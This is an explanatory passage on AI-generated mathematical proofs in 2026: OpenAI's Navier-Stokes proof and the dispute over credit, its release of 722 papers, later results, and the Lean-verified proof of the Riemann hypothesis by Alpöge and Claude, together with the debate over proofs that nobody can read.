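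In their solution the speed grows in proportion to s^(−1/2), the rate expected from the scaling of the equations, while in OpenAI's it grows slightly faster. The two results describe different kinds of breakdown, so neither makes the other redundant.

Tao judged the paper on the unforced case "technically human-readable" and its general strategy clear, but thought it still needed work to become a properly written proof. OpenAI had first shown in September that the Euler equations can break down without a force, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had since written a readable proof of this companion result.

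In September, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had taken a similar approach to the unforced Euler equations, training a neural network to find a candidate for a self-similar singularity. Tao found the candidate promising but noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still missing and might take an enormous effort. Apart from the neural network, AI played only a small part in the paper, mainly searching the literature and writing Lean code.

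### Who deserves the credit?

Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote in the statement he published with his results that the basic idea had come from them, not from a language model, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to finish the work with Córdoba but was pleased for Buckmaster.

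The European Mathematical Society took a similar view. In the *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), its leaders called OpenAI's proof a milestone and joined "in admiration and celebration". They also pointed out that its strategy is closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested in papers that OpenAI cites. Zheng's contribution includes a proof of breakdown for a version of the equations with weaker friction and a rough force, according to the references in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The society's main worry was that OpenAI had used an internal model unavailable to other mathematicians.

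The bitter part of the dispute was between Buckmaster and OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force by mid-August, and it passed Lean's check on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they planned to spend weeks making it readable. They published early, apologizing for the quality of the writing, because they had learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress.

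OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realized the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. The rumour was false, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted them, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes. By its account, it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize their priority in a joint announcement.

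Buckmaster's account of those conversations is much less friendly. He says that OpenAI at first told him the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned only during the call how large a team had been working on it. He also says OpenAI proposed that he alone write the paper presenting its result, without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He refused. Quanta Magazine noted at the time that the people involved gave different accounts of what had happened.

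The most serious question is whether OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's unpublished drafts, which they had been putting into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. "I was told the model did not look up user data," he wrote. He asked again about training and got no answer. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. This statement is more guarded than the summary in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, which said that OpenAI had denied all allegations.

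Buckmaster was suspicious because so few people were trying to prove C and D with a smooth force, and he doubted that a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI gave C and D to some of its groups from the start, and that the agents could read a saved copy of the internet that included the papers of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. OpenAI also argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that even the Euler theorems are different, because only one has a force. This is good evidence that the agents did not copy a finished proof, but weaker evidence that the model had learned nothing useful from the drafts. Only OpenAI's training records could settle whether it had.

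The rumour itself also helped, because it led OpenAI to try the Millennium problems that week. Timothy Gowers had suggested measuring difficulty in hints, and by that measure the belief that somebody has just solved a problem is a valuable hint.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the practical question for other mathematicians of whether they can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. A company that sells such tools and also competes to solve the same problems has a conflict of interest, even if it never looks at a customer's files. The two sides mostly agree on priority. OpenAI recognizes that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first with the forced Euler result, and claims the Navier–Stokes result with a smooth force for itself.

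### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 11 September in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). It wrote that the problem "has apparently been settled", that it shared the excitement of mathematicians around the world, and that it hoped to see "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work. It did not name OpenAI or object to the use of a force. It referred readers to its rules, described the process as "deliberately unhurried", and promised updates.

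Tao had made a similar point about understanding in the post he published hours before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical insight, and that without insight even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less than popular accounts suggest. He could not have adopted that standard in response to OpenAI's proof.

In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled. The institute did not yet count the proof as a prize solution, and its rules did not allow it to. The required two-year wait had not started, because OpenAI had posted its paper only on its own website.

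OpenAI says that it does not intend to claim the prize and that it released the result to report on its models' progress. Its decision may have less effect than it seems to, because the CMI does not take applications. The institute could still decide that OpenAI's proof solves the problem, and it could recognize other people for the ideas behind it. theHigherGeometer pointed to the clause that lets the CMI include people who did earlier work in an award, and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) also highlights this clause. The unforced result of November gives the CMI another possible solution to consider, this one by two named human authors. If their initial velocity meets Fefferman's conditions, the result also proves statement C, with a force of zero.

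## OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI put 722 mathematical papers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The same internal model, still unreleased, had written them. The papers offered results on 372 open problems, far more than any mathematician could read. People had mostly argued about one problem at a time, but now they began to argue about what such a total is worth and who should check the results.

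### What the model proved

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof had used up to 10,000 agents, and people passed ideas between them. If OpenAI's account is right, most of the October results had far less human help and count as fully autonomous on Google DeepMind's scale.

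One of the strongest results concerns the zeta function. Its non-obvious zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at each edge of this strip. The model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry no non-obvious zero has one below 1/8. This means the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8). The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

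Another paper extends a 1970 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The new result covers solutions in fractions. A third paper, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours.

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. That makes it much harder to believe that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which was reasonable to suspect after the unit distance and Jacobian disproofs.

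### What the total counts

OpenAI sorted its 722 papers into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI, and judge at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal.

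A total also means little without the number of attempts. The model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on about 9% of them, including claimed full solutions to about 6%. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the company had chosen the problems. The rate is well below the 45% that, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had announced earlier, but well above the 2.5% or less that Google DeepMind's agents had achieved on open Erdős problems, most of which were less important than the best problems here.

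The day after the release, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the failure rate (Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). The number of attempts partly addresses this complaint, but he also wanted to know how the model was trained and whether it had used Lean to correct its proofs as it worked. He argued that without this information, nobody could tell whether the system's ability would extend beyond mathematics.

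Some of the 372 results depend on others. The 62-page proof about solutions in fractions relies on two other papers in the release, and four papers cite the zeta function result. An error in one paper may therefore invalidate others. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error by 8 October. Two days later, Leech and colleagues counted fourteen more papers that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics.

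Those corrections don't show how many results were already known, trivial, or answers to the wrong question. All but four of Aletheia's 63 correct answers to Erdős problems had one of these faults. Mathematicians would have to examine the October results problem by problem to get a fair count.

### Checking the papers

By OpenAI's count, 300 main results from the 719 remaining papers (about 42%) had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

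Refereeing the roughly 420 papers without Lean proofs would take 840 to 1,260 reports at First Proof's rate of two or three specialists for each answer. Many of these papers would also take much longer to read than First Proof's answers, because First Proof had chosen questions with short solutions.

More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, which included "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's summary of the report. Signal Desk added that OpenAI had left other people to do the checking and deal with the damage to careers. A doctoral student may spend years on a problem that the model answers in three hours, and then be asked to referee the answer. Tao had already warned that proofs would become abundant while journals and prizes were still designed for a time when they were scarce.

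A Lean proof removes most of the work of checking correctness. Neal McBurnett, who was not involved in the release, downloaded all the Lean files and checked that they were internally consistent. He says in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that he didn't understand any of the proofs. That doesn't weaken his check, but the check can't show that the formal statements are faithful, that the results are new, or that the written papers give the same arguments as the Lean proofs.

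On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is easy for some results. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition, so there is little room for a mistake. Checking is harder for problems whose basic objects are not yet in Mathlib.

### Objections from mathematicians

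Mathematicians were already angry with OpenAI. In August, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported accusations of misconduct over ten earlier results. In September, 24 Fields medallists wrote a letter objecting to the company's methods, according to the Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026).

This time OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group's nine members are prominent researchers from institutions around the world. It had published recommendations in late September. As Сизов (2026) points out in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, the group first asked companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their internal models. OpenAI had run such tests.

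OpenAI followed some of the group's other advice. It published the results quickly and included some information about how the model found them, but it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten papers. The group had also suggested formal proofs for work that people don't understand, and more than half the papers had none. The group said that mathematicians would have to judge how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes its description of the papers as "the beginning, not the completion".

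OpenAI replied in its announcement that it has to test internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. Publishing the results more considerately would not fully settle the dispute, because a company that keeps testing its best model on open problems before anyone else can use it will reach many answers first. The European Mathematical Society had raised the same worry about the Navier–Stokes proof.

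Another complaint was that the results were hard to read. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results. In November, The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) still described many AI proofs as too big for people to understand, a problem that became extreme with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

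Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) called the release "judgment day for mathematics". Marcus complained that much of the social media discussion was applause from people who did not know what they were applauding.

### The local smoothing conjecture

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus. A sound wave that starts on a sphere and travels inwards reaches the centre from all sides at once and is briefly very loud there. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extremes are always brief, so that, averaged over time, a wave is hardly more concentrated than it was at the start.

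In three dimensions, one can measure how concentrated a wave u is by adding up |u|³ over all of space. Adding up |u|² would not work, because that total is roughly the wave's energy and stays about the same as the wave focuses. Cubing gives more weight to the peaks. Suppose that the wave starts at rest with shape f and contains only wavelengths close to 1/λ, where λ is large. The conjecture says that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C, the same for all such waves, with

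∫₀² ∫ |u|³ dx dt ≤ C λ^ε ∫ |f|³ dx.

In n dimensions, the exponent 3 becomes 2n/(n − 1).

The spherical wave shows why averaging over time matters. It starts as a shell of radius 1, thickness 1/λ and height 1. The shell's volume is about 1/λ, so ∫|f|³ is too. Part of the wave travels inwards and focuses into a ball of radius 1/λ, with volume about 1/λ³. Its height there must be about λ to keep the same energy. At that moment the integral of |u|³ over space is about λ³ × 1/λ³ = 1, which is λ times its starting value. But the wave stays this concentrated only for a time of about 1/λ, so the focus adds only about 1/λ to the left side. The moments before and after it add at most a factor of about log λ, which the factor λ^ε covers.

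The local smoothing conjecture matters because it implies others. One is Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, which concerns waves of a single wavelength that arrive from every direction at once. If the strength from each direction is limited, the conjecture limits how strong the combined wave can be, and over how much space. Local smoothing implies it through the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which gives a bound on a filter. Adding up a wave's shapes at different times, with suitable weights, filters out unwanted frequencies, so a bound on waves over time also bounds the filter. Tao proved in 1999 that the Bochner–Riesz conjecture implies the restriction conjecture.

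The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. It concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have full dimension, which is three in ordinary space.

To see why the restriction conjecture implies this, thicken the segments into tubes of width δ. About 1/δ² of them point in clearly different directions. Each has a volume of about δ², so their separate volumes add up to about 1. Now suppose that they overlap so much that together they fill only a small volume V. Send a beam of height 1 along each tube, with a random sign. About 1/V beams cross at a typical point, and because many cancel, their sum has a height of about V^(−1/2). The total of |u|³ is therefore about

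V^(−3/2) × V = V^(−1/2).

The restriction conjecture implies that this total grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/δ as the tubes get thinner. So V can't shrink as fast as any fixed power of δ, and the set has full dimension.

Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model used a new auxiliary equation to prove local smoothing in every dimension. This proof also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the model found the proof on 18 October and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) remarks that after about a year and a half, Wang and Zahl's breakthrough had become a special case of an AI result.

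This one proof is better evidence of ability than a long list of minor results would be. Experts had connected these conjectures and worked on them for decades, so it is hard to argue that they stayed open through neglect.

### "Raw research data"

OpenAI answered its critics in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the three results. It wrote that its manuscripts are "best understood as a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand them. This was a sensible concession, but it is hard to reconcile with counting solved problems. If the papers are raw data, their number measures how much the model produced, and mathematicians still have to work out what they have learned from it.

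The experts recommended a different kind of release for each result. OpenAI published the proof of local smoothing immediately on GitHub. The second result disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a computer can decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed it with Francis Zane, agreed to lead the effort to verify and explain the disproof, together with Ryan Williams of MIT.

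On 5 November 2026, the Hindustan Times wrote in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances.

The third result was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as rigorous mathematics. This alone does not solve the Millennium Prize problem, which also requires proof of a mass gap. The physicist David Gross chaired a committee of five to examine the proof. Its members included Arthur Jaffe, who had helped choose the prize problems. The committee withheld the material while it worked, which caused considerable controversy.

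In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

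This is the clearest example of what experts can add to a Lean check, and five of them took about a month to assess one submission. The committee thought the experience justified holding such material back for a short, fixed period, but decided that physicists should agree on any such policy openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they did, it would not delay any more releases. On 25 November it published everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed.

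## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which is the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude and published it only as Lean code. Experts confirmed it within a day, but nobody could explain why it worked. Mathematicians had argued since the 1970s about proofs that nobody can read in full, and that argument now extended to the most famous problem in their subject.

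### One zero and the primes

When s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this equals a product with one factor for each prime number, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore carries information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex values of s. If the real part of s is between 0 and 1, the original sum never settles on a value, but a related formula does:

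ζ(s) = (1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …) / (1 − 2^(1−s)).

Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, draws the terms of such sums as arrows laid tip to tail. For s = 1/2 + 14.1347i, the arrow for the number n has length 1/√n and is turned through an angle of 14.1347 × log n, and every second arrow is reversed. The chain winds around and slowly closes in on its starting point, so the total is zero. This value of s is the first of the non-obvious zeros, rounded to four decimal places.

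Each zero adds a wave to the distribution of the primes. Suppose we go through the primes and their powers up to x and count each power of a prime p as log p. The total is close to x, and the zeros account for almost all of the difference. The zero at 1/2 + 14.1347i and its mirror image at 1/2 − 14.1347i together produce a wave whose height is about

2√x / 14.1 ≈ 0.14√x,

or 141 when x is a million. The square root comes from the real part, 1/2. If the real part were 0.6, the height would grow like x^0.6 and reach about 560 at a million. At 10²⁴ it would be 250 times the height of the wave from the real zero. So a single zero to the right of the line, however far up, would eventually make the primes much more irregular than all the zeros on the line do.

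The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, calls this the best possible control over the error. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 78,628. For x = 10²⁴, OpenAI's October theorem had limited the error to roughly 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly 10¹², ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

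Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe how the primes are spread among sequences such as the numbers ending in 7.

### The August result

Anthropic had already set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude could not prove it, but Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it, and Claude helped another staff member produce a Lean proof.

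There are infinitely many zeros, so the "share" means the proportion of zeros up to some height, as that height increases. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage. Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

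Both seem to have been right about the August method, since Alpöge's account of the November proof starts from a different idea. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon by any method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, and in July some time in the 2040s. When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05%.

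Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that this makes the result different from earlier ones, where a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy. This is a good argument, although the passage Mowshowitz quotes doesn't identify anyone who had done so. It also matters that AI systems had tried the problem before and failed. Claude did so in the summer, and OpenAI included the open Millennium problems in its September run.

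### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge told the story in a four-page announcement that he posted with the code. His timeline starts on 6 October, the day OpenAI released its 722 papers. He recognized one argument in the release as a version of Stepanov's method with an important ingredient missing. OpenAI had included that argument even though another method gave a stronger result.

Sergei Stepanov had used his method on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved this analogue in the twentieth century. Suppose we want to show that some equation has few solutions. Stepanov's idea is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not merely zero but zero many times over, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if we count each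 one as often as it repeats. If there are N solutions and each repeats m times, then mN is at most D, so

N ≤ D/m.

The number m is the multiplicity, and a larger m gives a better bound. Mathematicians check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, and Alpöge compared the task to "differentiating whole numbers".

Alpöge and Claude first combined two ideas in a simpler setting and gave a very short proof of the known analogue. They then looked for a counterpart of multiplicity among automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. By 20 October they had settled on the weighted sum over primes that the final proof uses. Alpöge wrote that success was assured once they reached a multiplicity of two, because they could then increase it by repeating an operation called a theta lift, which carries an automorphic form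 from one group of symmetries to another.

Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting but knew little about automorphic forms on the larger groups involved. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude supplied the technical knowledge and the step that astonished him most, which was to propose, for a sum over the numbers up to X, a chain of about √X theta lifts, each playing the role of one more unit of multiplicity.

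If this account is accurate, the result belongs in the middle of Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy, since both Alpöge and Claude made essential contributions. Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's repeated, expert guidance of Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's researchers also deserve some credit for publishing the argument he started from, and he thanked them for their good taste. It is hard to say how far another number theorist would have got with the same model, because few mathematicians have both Alpöge's skill and his access to Anthropic's models and computers.

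He had the proof by Monday 16 November but did not announce it until Friday. He called the timing "horrible" and said there had been a constraint to respect, which Quanta Magazine took to mean Anthropic's stock market flotation that week. He took sole responsibility for not waiting longer.

### The route of the argument

Alpöge did not publish a readable version of the argument, so most of what people know about it comes from guides to the Lean code. One is an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the proof into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that follow from it.

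The estimate concerns this sum over the whole numbers n up to y:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last two terms remove the steady growth of the sum, leaving mainly the waves from the zeros. The zero at 1/2 + 14.1347i and its mirror image contribute a wave of height 0.01√y. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the waves together stay within about 0.046√y of zero, apart from a constant.

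A zero with a real part of 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like y^0.6 and eventually far exceeds that limit. Because a wave goes up as well as down, an upper bound on G is enough to rule out the zero. The proof establishes such a bound, only slightly higher than √y, on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. These stretches are more than long enough for a wave to rise, since the wave from the first zero repeats every time y grows by 56%, and those from higher zeros repeat faster.

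The ceiling applies to a combination of G with similar sums, but each zero enters the combination with a positive weight, so the sums can't cancel its wave. Waves from different zeros might also mask one another for a while. To separate them, the proof uses the Mellin transform, which turns each zero into a point where a new function becomes infinite. If there were a zero to the right of the line, high derivatives of that function would reveal it, contradicting the ceiling. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

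The ceiling is the difficult part. It needs the long chains of theta lifts and deep results that connect automorphic forms to the symmetries of algebraic equations. "It basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years," the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote in an online discussion quoted by Quanta Magazine.

The fullest early guide in ordinary mathematical language is by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing it and describes it on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The guide deduces the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and an inequality that serves as the ceiling. It reduces this inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, but proves none of them outright, and marks where it relies on the Lean code.

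### Checking 17 million lines

The proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after working through Kevin Buzzard's four conditions.

Experts vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the obvious zeros −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

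Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs then confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

The remaining condition was that the proof be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy that contained only the raw proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

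Rubinstein ran his own checks on his university's computers, compiling every file and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then used an independent kernel to check the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results they rest on. His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis. According to 爱范儿, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who was among the first to compile the code, put the chance of an error at about zero.

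The Riemann proof was published only as code, so unlike OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, it had no written paper that could differ from the Lean version. Torres (2026) notes this advantage in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### Shorter versions

Alpöge had predicted that somebody would simplify the proof almost immediately. On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines meant for reading. McBurnett calculates that this is roughly 58 times shorter than the original. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them had accepted it after five hours.

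Alpöge had mentioned that his attempts to generate a written proof, which he had decided were not worth publishing, came to more than 250,000 pages. Headlines wrongly presented this as the length of the proof. At fifty lines to a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages. That is still very long, and Lean code is hard to read, but a group of specialists could divide it up and study it.

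The number of readable accounts also grew. Rubinstein's guide went from 164 pages to 265 in a day, and he followed it with a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that samples the prime sum only at fourth powers of whole numbers, but it did not derive its central arithmetic bound. By early December, people could follow much of the analysis but still depended on Lean for at least part of the hard estimate.

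Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to the zeta functions of whole families of other number systems, although its result assumes three published theorems that Axiom had not formalized.

### A human proof on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript on his teaching blog. In it Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis without using AI. Masullo had worked on it for twelve years, and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. 爱范儿 reports that they had planned to spend another year on revisions and expert review, and published early because of the AI proof.

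Masullo's manuscript builds on a formula that relates a sum over primes to a sum over zeros. In 1998 the mathematician Alain Connes restated this formula in terms of infinite-dimensional spaces, but his version worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend it to all primes at once. He then chose an unusually coarse way to measure functions, so that only zeros in a narrow strip would be detected, and shrank the strip to the critical line.

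About eight hours after the manuscript appeared, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Around ninety volunteers and their AI agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found that 293 of its statements were false as printed and that the whole claim depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

The first of these findings may be less serious than it sounds. Long manuscripts contain slips, and an author can often repair a false statement by adding a missing condition. The step equivalent to the hypothesis is a much more serious fault, because assuming it amounts to assuming the conclusion. The other proof shows that this step is true, but Masullo's manuscript gives no independent reason to believe it. He may still find one, and his ideas could be useful in other ways.

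Newspapers presented the two announcements as a contest between people and machines. The number theorist Frank Calegari objected to this in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog, Persiflage. He thought it was a mistake for Vakil, in his position, to appear to endorse an unchecked proof, and said he would not have picked this example to represent human mathematics. The comparison matters for the wider dispute because Alpöge's code turned out to be correct and Masullo's manuscript did not, although only the manuscript was written for people to read.

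### Is an unread proof enough?

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Conrad was much more critical, telling the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede give a philosophical case against formal proofs that nobody can follow. For most of history, they write, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas to prove more. A proof that people can follow also gives readers their own reasons to believe the theorem. They may choose to trust an expert, but in principle they can check every step themselves. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think that a proof should be intelligible and shareable as well as valid. In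 their view, a proof that nobody can follow provides certainty but not the understanding that made certainty valuable.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also argues that somebody has to answer for a scientific result, and that no person can honestly answer for a document that no person understands. The association objects to the power that unreadable proofs give to AI companies, which own the machines that mathematicians would have to trust, and which use famous theorems as publicity. It argues that the hypothesis was valuable because the search for a proof guided the growth of large areas of mathematics, and that an unreadable proof cannot do the same.

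Those who consider the question settled accept that explanation matters. Calegari tells his own students that understanding is the goal. But he asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash because he couldn't explain it all. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and Calegari thinks Conrad was still applying a rule from that time. Calegari borrowed Daniel Litt's comparison of AI mathematics to a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, so everyone could now try to read it, and Calegari concluded that the work on RH could begin. (He later agreed with a reader that the image made Alpöge sound too passive.)

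There is also a practical argument. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if", because they need only the truth of the hypothesis, not the reason for it. The generalized hypothesis has similar consequences. In the 1970s, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but he could guarantee the answer only by assuming the generalized hypothesis. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, the test requires a simple calculation for each whole number up to 2(log n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. The guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

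The critics have the weaker case on correctness. The association wrote on the day of the release that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The certification came a day later and gave better assurance than refereeing does for almost any journal article. De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is also less decisive than it looks. People who check the Lean proof have to trust software, but they can run the check themselves with several independent programs. Number theorists already rely on trust too, since few have checked every theorem their own work depends on.

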